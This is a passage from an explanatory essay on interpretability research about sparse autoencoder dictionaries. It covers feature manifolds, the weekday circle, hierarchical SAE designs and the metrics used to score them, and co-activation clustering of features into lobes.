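But some manifolds split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by making overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. They couldn't get blocks of different sizes to work. When every block was three-dimensional, one block sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated straight features. When they trained blocks on real vision models, most features were spread over several blocks. *Guided Group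 Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also warns that giving a block room for a whole concept doesn't ensure that training will put the concept there, and investigates whether labelled objects can help.

Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer on InceptionV1 and found one block that was active for curves of every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the variation in the block followed a pattern that completed one cycle, 18% followed a pattern that completed two, and 12% followed a pattern that completed three. The two-cycle pattern may explain why some of the network's curve detectors respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

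They conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. That seems right for the SAE's features but is less clear for the neurons, which exist without any dictionary and whose weights rotate with their orientation. It may be correct to describe them both as a family of features and as a continuous manifold. Gurnee and colleagues take this view of character counts, where the features helped them find the mechanism and the curve was better for explaining it.

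Researchers can also use blocks to find variables they haven't studied in the network. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions and searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that followed the lighting. One block tracked the brightness of the scene and another tracked the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. In SDXL, an image generator, moving within a block for pretzels produced different pictures of pretzels.

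All of these results come from image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly if applied directly, so it is an open question whether they would help with the dictionaries that prompted Olah's worry.

### How many features could manifolds absorb?

Manifolds could account for a large part of a dictionary if SAEs use many features to represent each one. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when this would happen.

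They treat training as dividing N dictionary features among the network's true features, some of which may be manifolds. The frequency of the i-th most common true feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), so it falls faster with rank when α is larger. The loss on a manifold falls as n^−β, where n is the number of dictionary features assigned to it, so when β is smaller, the SAE keeps gaining a little by dividing the manifold into finer tiles.

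If β is larger than α, the gains from tiling soon run out, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would contain only about five times as many true features, because many of the added latents would tile manifolds that had already been found.

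A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet a dictionary of 100 million features captured just 3 million true ones. Nearly all the others covered small pieces of that manifold.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shape of real manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the SAEs could devote thousands of features to a sphere. But real features vary in strength, which moves points towards or away from the origin. With this variation included, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

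Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in real dictionaries by searching for pairs of features with nearly identical decoder directions, which neighbouring tiles should have. They didn't find many such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of features had a very close neighbour, although some could be duplicates. They leave open the question of whether real dictionaries contain tiling.

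I think the milder case is more likely for language models, and it limits how much manifolds can help. If a typical manifold has three dimensions and takes six features, replacing each set of six with one manifold would shrink a list of a million features to about 167,000 entries, even if every feature belonged to a manifold. With ten features per manifold, as for the character count, 100,000 entries would remain. Dilution could raise the number of features per manifold, but none of these works estimates what share of a language model's dictionary belongs to manifolds.

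The extreme case would shrink the list far more, from 100 million to 3 million in the simulation. It would also mean that the SAE caused much of the list's length, and that the dictionary had missed many rare features while tiling a common one.

### Is the space between the days empty?

Points can lie on a circle without forming a continuous feature. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the weekday circle in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that it behaves more like seven separate states.

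They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the model's activations along it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, activity in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. Doing it in a late layer changed the output smoothly. Earlier researchers had taken such smoothness as evidence of continuity, but Gupta and colleagues argue that late layers turn activations into outputs fairly directly, with little computation left to shift the activations towards one day or another.

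Gupta and colleagues also ran something close to Olah's midnight test. Engels and colleagues had reported that early and late times of day shift the activations towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model mostly stored the time of day in a direction almost perpendicular to the circle. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move along the time-of-day direction changed it by one to two hours.

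As prompts became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed close to the line for one day or the other. This suggests that the space between Monday and Tuesday doesn't represent uncertainty about which of the two is correct. The researchers then analysed nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. Once they subtracted the effect of the preceding words, the activations fell into seven clusters with little in between.

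This is good evidence against a continuous week, but it has some weaknesses. Part of the clicking pattern arises because the names of the days are separate tokens, and researchers don't fully understand why models are less sensitive to changes in some regions than in others. Weekdays are also an easy case for the sceptic because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues left colour and other continuous concepts for later work.

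Even a circle with gaps helps shorten a list of features, because a plane and seven angles describe all seven days of the week and their order. It is less useful for controlling a model, since a point halfway between two days may not mean anything. A smooth curve through a few averages therefore shouldn't count as a continuous feature until someone has checked that the model puts real inputs between those averages and treats those inputs as intermediate.

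Temperature, age and the number of characters in a line are more plausible candidates, because intermediate values exist and occur in text. Many other concepts have no obvious intermediate values. There is nothing halfway between the Golden Gate Bridge and a security flaw in code, and the names of San Francisco's coffee shops don't vary along a continuous scale. If Olah is right that rare features like these make up most of a network, manifolds will cover only a minority of its features.

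## Do features form a hierarchy from general to specific?

Concepts that don't vary continuously from one to another can still differ in how general they are. In a feature hierarchy, a general feature (the parent) has more specific features (its children) below it. For example, "tennis" might be the parent of "tennis racket" and "tennis serve". The children can have children of their own.

If features form a hierarchy, a child feature should be more specific in meaning than its parent, and the parent should be active whenever the child is. For example, a photograph that activates "tennis racket" should also activate "tennis". The child doesn't have to be a kind of its parent, since a racket isn't a kind of tennis.

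A hierarchy would let a reader stop at any level of detail, or follow the branches down to a particular feature. If every parent had ten children, a million specific features would sit six levels down, and finding one would mean reading about 60 labels. The top three levels would have only 1,110 features, few enough for one person to learn. In a family, we can predict a curve detector's rotated copies from the detector itself, but in a hierarchy we can't predict the children of "tennis" from "tennis" alone.

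### Nested concepts as perpendicular steps

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out how a hierarchy should look at the very end of a language model, where it chooses the next token. The model has a fixed vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. If x is the final activation vector, the probability of each token is

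P(y) ∝ exp(x · g(y))

Park and colleagues define a concept by the tokens that have it. One concept is subordinate to another if all its tokens also belong to the other. For example, "mammal" is subordinate to "animal".

Suppose we add a vector v_animal to the activations to make the model more likely to name an animal. If this also made "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Adding it changes the logarithm of P(dog)/P(eagle) by v_animal · g(dog) − v_animal · g(eagle), so the two products must be equal if the vector represents only "animal". The same holds for any pair of animals, so every animal word must have the same product with v_animal. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a product of zero.

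From this, Park and colleagues prove that v_animal is perpendicular to v_mammal − v_animal. The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular step that specifies the kind of animal. Another step, perpendicular to everything before it, leads to "dog":

v_dog = v_animal + (v_mammal − v_animal) + (v_dog − v_mammal)

Alternatives at the same level, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape, and don't have to be perpendicular to one another.

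The researchers tested the theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For Gemma, they used 593 categories of nouns and 364 of verbs. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. The inner product of the category's vector with the token vectors of these remaining words was roughly as predicted, while for random words it was near zero. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words.

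The right angles are weaker evidence of a hierarchy. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the theory, reports right angles almost everywhere, including between joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. They also appeared for categories made of random objects and for the token vectors of an untrained model.

The cause is partly a step called whitening, which Park and colleagues apply to the token vectors before measuring angles. It shifts and stretches the vectors so that they spread out equally in every direction, which makes most of them nearly perpendicular. Suppose six tokens have exactly perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we arbitrarily call the first three, with vectors a, b and c, "bleggs". The vector for "blegg" is their average, (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with a is ⅓, and so is its squared length, so it is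 perpendicular to a − (a + b + c)/3. The theorem holds for this nonsense category, and it would hold for any other nested categories we made up. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random directions in that many dimensions are nearly so, with a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

Park replied that the nonsense result depends on using the same words to estimate both parent and child. When the researchers split the words between the two estimates, only the real vectors stayed at right angles, and the shuffled ones did not. This is better evidence for the hierarchy than the original angles. The test on new words is also good evidence that the categories are real, because new members of a category of random objects would share no direction.

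The theory still covers only the model's output vocabulary, so it can't handle a concept that takes several tokens, such as Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by fitting linear maps from a child concept's representation in one layer to its parent's in a later layer. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to patterns in which words appear together in text. If that is right, finding the geometry doesn't show that a model uses the hierarchy.

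### Nested dictionaries

Even if a network represents concepts hierarchically, an ordinary SAE tends to lose part of the hierarchy. Feature splitting can remove a general parent feature, and absorption can stop it from activating on some inputs where it should. Researchers have therefore changed how they train SAEs.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations as well as they could alone, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. Apart from a small term to prevent dead features, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

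L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features.

To see why this discourages absorption, take the word "short" again, with x = a + b for perpendicular directions a ("starts with S") and b ("short") of length 1. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the general feature is active, the smallest dictionary misses only b, and its error is 1. If the general feature is inactive, the error is 2. In an ordinary SAE, the "short" feature could represent a as well as b, so the general feature could be inactive without increasing the error, but the smallest dictionary lacks the "short" feature.

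With about 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar ordinary SAE. It needed one feature for each first letter, while the ordinary SAE spread the information over three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Most of its other scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, whereas those of other designs often got worse.

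But the result is a ranking from general to specific, not a tree. The dictionary doesn't record which of the first 2,048 features is the parent of a later one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method also doesn't guarantee that the same features will reappear in another training run.

Another version nests the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. It reconstructs each input from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to the whole dictionary. All the features are ranked again for each input, so none has a permanent position as general or specific.

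### Explaining what is left over

Matching pursuit chooses features one after another. It picks the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and looks for the feature that best matches the remainder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE called MP-SAE around this procedure. At each step, with remainder r and feature directions dᵢ of length 1, it selects the i with the largest product dᵢ · r, and replaces r with

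r − (dᵢ · r) dᵢ

The new remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. This suits Park's geometry, in which the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal". Training adjusts the directions to make the final remainder small.

For example, let x = (5, 2), with features in the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their dot products with x are 5 and 4.6, so both seem strongly present. Matching pursuit selects the first feature and subtracts its contribution, (5, 0), which leaves (0, 2). The second feature's dot product with this remainder is only 1.6, because the subtraction removed 3 of the original 4.6.

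On artificial data arranged in a tree, MP-SAE recovered both the similarities within each level and the separation between levels, while other designs, including a Matryoshka SAE, did not. MP-SAEs also reconstruct the activations of real networks very well, but *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that on GPT-2 Small they showed more absorption and splitting than ordinary TopK SAEs, and their features were harder to interpret. Good results on an artificial tree therefore don't carry over reliably to a language model.

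### Building in parents and children

The H-SAE makes the hierarchy part of the dictionary. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, gave every feature of an ordinary SAE a small SAE of its own, which runs only when that feature is active. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ [ zⱼ dⱼ + Uⱼ Sⱼ(Vⱼ x) ], summed over the active parents

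where zⱼ is the parent's strength and dⱼ is its direction. Vⱼ maps the activations into a space of four or eight dimensions, Sⱼ is the small SAE, and Uⱼ maps its output back. Each Sⱼ has 16 or 64 children and keeps only the strongest. The main loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂_parents‖²

whose second term rewards parents that are useful without their children. Two smaller penalties encourage sparsity and discourage redundant parents.

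Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on activations of Gemma 2 2B from Wikipedia articles in many languages. One parent feature responded to marriage and had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another covered the Bay Area, with a child for Stanford. The H-SAE reconstructed activations much better than an ordinary SAE with as many top-level features, with little extra computation, and had less absorption. It also duplicated fewer features across languages. To measure this, the researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features on the last token of each version. On average, 8.4 of the 16 features differed between English and French for the H-SAE, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

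A Tree SAE can have more than two levels. Cao and colleagues gave each feature below the top level one parent in a more general layer, and set the child's strength to zero whenever the parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on. During training, the method reassigns dead children to parents in proportion to each parent's accumulated loss on the tokens where it is active. For example, if two parents have accumulated losses of 60 and 30 and three children are being reassigned, the first parent gets two and the second gets one.

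Cao and colleagues also argue that earlier work used too weak a test for whether one feature is the parent of another. Researchers usually called a feature a parent if it was active on nearly all the tokens that activated the child. A feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens can pass this test for many children without having any clear meaning. In another case, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" passed as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words.

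Their additional test uses the direction d* that best distinguishes tokens where the child is active from all other tokens. The score is the smaller of two similarities,

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

so it is high only if both features point towards the child's concept. The time feature points towards "weekdays" but not towards "Republican", so the false pair scores badly.

On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had substantially more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs. They matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and reconstructed the activations better, but had many dead features. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests they weren't duplicates. The comparison favours the Tree SAE somewhat, because Cao and colleagues designed it to satisfy the two conditions they then measured. The "true" direction d* also comes from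 the child's own activity, so the score doesn't measure whether the child represents a sensible concept.

### What should a hierarchy satisfy?

These methods are hard to compare because each group of researchers used its own tests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) proposed seven requirements and a score for each. None of the scores needs a human-made hierarchy for comparison.

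Their measure of interpretability checks whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. If ã(x) is the feature's strength on image x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

s = Σ ã(x) ã(x′) sim(x, x′) / Σ ã(x) ã(x′)

summed over pairs of images, where sim is the cosine similarity of the two images' activations in the original network. A feature for tennis rackets should score higher than one for sport, so the researchers also use s to measure how specific a feature is. In the table, p is a parent, c is a child, and a is a feature's strength.

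| Requirement | In the tennis example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Images that activate "tennis" have something in common | s |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" | Share of links with s(p) < s(c) |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are related | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" is active whenever "tennis racket" is | P(p active, given c active) |
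| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is at least as strong as "tennis racket" | P(a_p ≥ a_c, given both active) |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, one of its children usually is too | P(at least one child active, given p active) |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" gets stronger as its children do | Rank correlation of a_p with the strongest child, when any child is active |

For example, suppose "tennis racket" is active on 200 images and "tennis" is active on 190 of them. The activation implication score is 190/200, or 0.95. Unlike this score, the frequent refinement score depends on the total number of images that activate "tennis". If "tennis" is active on 500 images and 325 of them activate at least one of its children, the frequent refinement score is 325/500, or 0.65.

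The child can reasonably be stronger than the parent on a particular image, because a network may be more confident that the image shows an egg than that a chicken laid it. Grandien and colleagues therefore judge the scores over a whole dataset. To check the abstractness score, they applied it to the human-made hierarchy of categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The more specific category scored higher in 94% of cases.

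### Mostly two levels

Grandien and colleagues tested six SAE designs, each with about 6,144 features: an ordinary TopK SAE, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE, an MP-SAE, an H-SAE, and an EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to separate groups of features. They trained each one on image activations from CLIP, DINOv2 (a vision model trained without captions) and Gemma 4 E2B. The study didn't cover text or the Tree SAE.

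The H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy, but the researchers had to build one for the others. They linked a parent feature to a child if the parent was active during at least 90% of the child's activity, weighted by the child's strength. They then removed very small groups, features with implausibly many children, and links that skipped a level. For CLIP, they used 500,000 images to build each hierarchy and another 500,000 to score it. The table gives averages over three training runs.

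| SAE trained on CLIP | Features in the hierarchy | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | none | – | – |

About a third of the ordinary SAE's features formed a hierarchy in which children were usually more specific than their parents and siblings were similar. But parents and children were often inconsistent in strength, and many active parents had no active child.

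Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had many features below the second level. One of its branches grouped birds and divided chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. The same branch included angels, presumably because of the wings. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP learned from captions, so a shared word can bring together things that look nothing alike. Some branches made little sense, including one that combined birds in flight with plants and pictures of the moon.

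The hierarchy's deeper levels are less useful than their size suggests. Features became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but barely more so after that. About 1,700 features, mostly at the deeper levels, may be near-duplicates because they were active on so many of the same images as a sibling.

The nested-dictionary version had less ordinary absorption, but its features were mostly abstract, with no clear progression from general to specific. This is consistent with the good results of Bussmann and colleagues, who measured absorption and other properties of features in a language model, but not whether the features formed a hierarchy.

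The H-SAE did worst on meaning. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the abstractness score was close to zero. The features satisfied activation implication only because the design forces them to. These results seem to conflict with the marriage and airport examples from Gemma, but those were selected from a much larger H-SAE. The CLIP version had only 361 parents, and every image activated 32 of them. Each active parent also had to activate a child, even if none was relevant. So the failure may reflect the H-SAE's size or the switch from text to images, but it shows that imposing a hierarchy doesn't make it meaningful.

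The differences between designs were similar across the three networks, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how SAEs are trained. Even the best hierarchy would save a reader only a modest amount of work. With nested sparsity, 371 top-level features represent the 3,341 in the hierarchy, but about 2,800 others remain outside it. To cover the whole dictionary at its most general level, a reader would still need to read about 3,170 labels, roughly half of the original list, compared with about two-thirds for the ordinary SAE.

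### When a child weakens its parent

Grandien and colleagues also identified a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Suppose "tennis racket" has strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images, and "tennis" has strengths of 8, 6, 5 and 4. The parent is active every time and never weaker than the child, so activation implication and dominance are both perfect. But "tennis" falls as "tennis racket" rises, so their rank correlation is −1.

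This can happen if the child's direction includes a small part of the parent's. Let a be the direction for "tennis", b the perpendicular step to "tennis racket", and s the strength of the racket. If the child's direction is b + 0.2a, then

a + s b = (1 − 0.2s) a + s (b + 0.2a)

The reconstruction is exact, but the parent's strength is now 1 − 0.2s. It falls from 0.8 when s is 1 to 0.2 when s is 4, and reaches zero when s is 5, where the soft form becomes ordinary absorption. A penalty on strength encourages this arrangement because, at s = 1, the total penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.82λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so something else must cause the effect there. Perhaps the child's direction compensates for inputs on which the parent is just outside the K strongest features.

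The correlation was positive on average for every design that produced a hierarchy, but each also had a substantial number of groups in which it was negative. Matryoshka training reduces ordinary absorption without eliminating the soft form. Soft absorption can make a feature's strength an unreliable measure of how much of a concept is present. It also makes a model harder to control, because switching off "tennis" would leave the part of the concept that "tennis racket" carries.

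Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children might be more useful than a sparser one without them. That seems sensible for studying a hierarchy, although it also leaves more active features to read on each input.

### Should training impose the hierarchy?

Imposing a hierarchy guarantees some of the requirements, but doing so doesn't by itself make the features correct. An H-SAE or a Tree SAE switches off a child feature whenever its parent is inactive, so if "tennis" wrongly fails to activate on an image, "tennis racket" can't activate either. During training, the reconstruction loss pushes "tennis" towards activating on such images.

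Finding the hierarchy afterwards lets the features determine its shape, but a search based on activity will miss the pairs that absorption has damaged most. For example, the "starts with S" feature would never appear as the parent of the "short" feature. The surviving links have high activation implication scores because the researchers selected them for high scores. Links based on when features fire can also be false, as the time and politics example shows.

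The best approach so far is probably in between: train the SAE in a way that discourages absorption, then look for the links afterwards. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity did this and had the largest and deepest of the hierarchies found after training. Grandien and colleagues propose going further by fixing the top levels in training and leaving the lower ones free. Whether either approach would produce a deep hierarchy in a language model is still unknown. (Kai Wittenmayer and colleagues, who devised the method for finding links, also tested their feature graphs in a user study.)

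### One tree or several?

In a single tree, each feature has at most one parent, but many concepts belong under several. A tennis racket belongs with tennis and also with sports equipment. Park and colleagues give the example of animals. We can divide them into birds and mammals or into those that live in houses and those that live in water, and neither division fits inside the other.

A tree also handles families badly. In the example of 100 languages and 10,000 concepts, a tree that divided the features by language first would repeat all 10,000 concepts under each language, and one that divided them by concept first would repeat all 100 languages under each concept. Two separate orders, one for language and one for concept, would avoid the repetition.

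Grandien and colleagues allowed a feature to have several parents, and the hierarchies they found overlap a great deal. In the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE, 2,970 features below the top level had 6,170 links to parents, or about two each, compared with about one and a half each in the ordinary SAE. Near-duplicate parents and accidental links probably inflate these numbers, so they don't show that most features belong under two parents. But they suggest that several overlapping hierarchies would describe the features better than one tree, which is a disadvantage for the H-SAE and the Tree SAE because both allow only one parent per feature.

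## Do features that fire together form modules?

Features can also belong together without one being more general than another. A module is a group of features that work together on some part of a network's task. If a dictionary divided into modules with only weak connections between them, it would be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, and people could study one module at a time.

Researchers usually look for modules through co-activation, which is when two features fire on the same token or in the same stretch of text. Co-activations are easy to count, and researchers don't have to guess in advance what the modules will be about. It is much harder to show that features that fire together also work together.

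### Building a co-activation graph

Two features count as firing together if both fire within the same window of text, so the first step is to choose the window's length. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used blocks of 256 tokens. The researchers studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, of which 41 are active on an average token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of texts, and took at most four blocks from each.

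Raw counts are misleading, because two common features will often fire in the same block by chance. The second step is therefore to turn the counts into affinities. Li and colleagues tried five formulas, and the phi coefficient gave the groups that best matched the features' directions:

φ = (n₁₁ n₀₀ − n₁₀ n₀₁) / √(a (N − a) b (N − b))

Here N is the number of blocks. The first feature fires in a of them and the second in b. Both features fire in n₁₁ blocks, only the first in n₁₀, only the second in n₀₁, and neither in n₀₀.

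Suppose there are 1,000 blocks, each feature fires in 100 of them, and the two fire together in 50. Then n₁₁, n₁₀ and n₀₁ are all 50, and n₀₀ is 850, so

φ = (50 × 850 − 50 × 50) / (100 × 900) = 40,000 / 90,000 ≈ 0.44

Unrelated features with the same frequencies would fire together in about 10 blocks, which gives a φ of 0. Features that always fired together would have a φ of 1.

The choice of formula affects which features are strongly linked. Simple matching, another of the five, is the share of blocks in which both features fire or neither does. The unrelated features would agree on 820 of the 1,000 blocks and score 0.82, because both are usually inactive. Phi avoids this problem but tends to give higher scores to pairs with similar frequencies. If one feature fires in 500 blocks and another in 10 of those 500, φ is 0.10. A general parent feature and a rare child would therefore have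 a weak link, even if the child never fired without its parent.

The last step is spectral clustering. It gives each feature i a number xᵢ, chosen to make

Σ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

small, where Aᵢⱼ is the affinity between features i and j. A rule against giving every feature the same number prevents the trivial solution. Suppose features A and B have an affinity of 0.5, C and D also have an affinity of 0.5, and every other pair has 0.1. The best solution gives A and B one number and C and D its negative, which separates the two pairs. For more groups, the algorithm finds several such sets of numbers, uses them as coordinates, and divides the features into clusters of nearby points. Researchers choose how many clusters they want, and the algorithm returns that many whether or not the graph has natural divisions.

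### Structure at three scales

Li and colleagues call these clusters lobes, by analogy with the lobes of the brain. When they divided the features into two lobes, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary debates, and one for scientific papers. The three lobes average over 5,000 features each, so you can't infer much about what a feature does from its lobe.

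The researchers clustered the features into lobes by when they fired, without using their decoder directions, so they could then check whether features in the same lobe also lie near one another in activation space. They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions, and the agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features it hadn't seen, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions.

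At a smaller scale, the researchers searched for parallelograms, a possible sign of feature families. If a single direction leads from a country to its capital, the step from Austria to Vienna should be about the same as the step from Switzerland to Bern. But when they clustered the differences between pairs of SAE features, they found mostly noise.

To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with known relations. Directions that had nothing to do with the relation were distorting the parallelograms. In the earliest layer, the largest of these mainly tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. They then applied linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate one relation from another and discards those that vary within a relation. The parallelograms became much clearer. However, the method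 has to be told which pairs share a relation, so it tightens the clusters partly by design. The improvement was also in the activations, not in the dictionary.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how much the whole cloud of feature directions varies along each of its main axes. For random directions, the variances would be fairly similar. In layer 12, the variance instead fell roughly as a power law, k^−0.47 for the k-th axis, so the hundredth axis had about a ninth of the variance of the first. In layers 0 and 24, the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25, so the hundredth axis had about a third. The researchers suggest that the middle layers may be compressing information into fewer directions, but they don't explain why any of this structure forms. The cloud's overall shape also doesn't help identify which features belong together.

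### Why 954 standard deviations isn't enough

A result this far from chance rules out luck, but it doesn't show how strong the relationship is. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is barely biased, yet after a million tosses its number of heads would be 20 standard deviations above the average for a fair coin. With 16,000 features, even a modest agreement between lobes and directions would be far outside the range that shuffled labels produce.

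The comparison also rules out only the possibility that the lobes are unrelated to the directions. Features could still be neighbours because the network uses them together, or because the words that activate them appear in the same texts.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that the statistics of text are enough to produce clusters. They trained a small autoencoder only to compress and restore lists of words. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, ignoring word order. When the network compressed each list to 200 numbers, the word vectors clustered by meaning, into groups such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 numbers but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

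In this network, interference between features can be useful. If the vector for "December" points partly towards "Christmas", a mention of December adds to the evidence that the passage also mentions Christmas, which it often does. For 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from the whole passage than from the word alone. It also placed the twelve months around a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages.

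Prieto and colleagues contrast this with geometry that a network needs for a calculation. They trained another network to work out the direction from one US city to another, on data in which each pair of cities appeared only once. The network couldn't learn from co-occurrence which cities were close, but it still learned to arrange them as on a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the representation that held the map coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only that part. They suggest checking whether a geometric pattern matches co-activation, because a match would point to the statistics of the data as its source. The lobes in Gemma do match co-activation, so their geometry isn't good evidence that the network computes in modules.

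A stricter test would use the null model described earlier and look for lobes in a dictionary trained on a network with random weights.

### Do the groups just follow topics?

The two features with a φ of 0.44 might have no connection beyond a shared topic. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 blocks are about football, and each feature fires in half of those blocks, independently of the other, and nowhere else. Each then fires in 100 blocks and the two fire together in 50, exactly as before. But within the football blocks φ is 0, so the topic explains the entire link. (The Ising couplings described earlier could remove such a link, but only if the dictionary also had a feature for football.)

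Long windows make the problem worse. With 41 features active on each token, at most about 210,000 distinct pairs can share a token in a 256-token block. If 2,000 different features fire in the block, they form about two million pairs, and roughly nine in ten never share a token. The features in these pairs might still interact, since attention moves information between tokens, but firing in the same block is weak evidence that they do.

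Topic modelling, an established way to sort documents, uses very similar counts to find words that tend to appear in the same documents. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) describes a topic model that replaces the words with SAE features and counts how often each one fires strongly in a document. To get good topics, the method first filters out features that have little to do with the subject, such as low-level grammatical ones, but a search for computational modules would need to keep them.

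Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the ordinary SAE loss from a topic model. They assume that a document's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole document, is a sum of many small contributions from different topics plus some noise. Under further assumptions, finding the most probable strength for each topic means minimising the SAE loss. They conclude that SAE features are better understood as themes than as controls for a model's behaviour. The derivation shows that an SAE can work as a topic model, but it can't establish that features are only topics, because other assumptions lead to the same loss.

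There is some direct evidence that a document's context affects features for many tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, compared natural documents with sequences of sentences taken from different documents. After a feature fired, the model's activations stayed aligned with its direction for longer in the natural documents. The researchers then trained an SAE that learns how long each feature should persist. Most features were short-lived, but the most persistent ones predicted the current subject nearly as well as features selected using subject labels.

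The mixed-up sequences would also make a good control for a co-activation graph. A link that still appeared after the mixing couldn't come from a topic that runs through a whole document. Another option is to calculate φ separately for each type of document, as in the football example.

### Maps of a textbook

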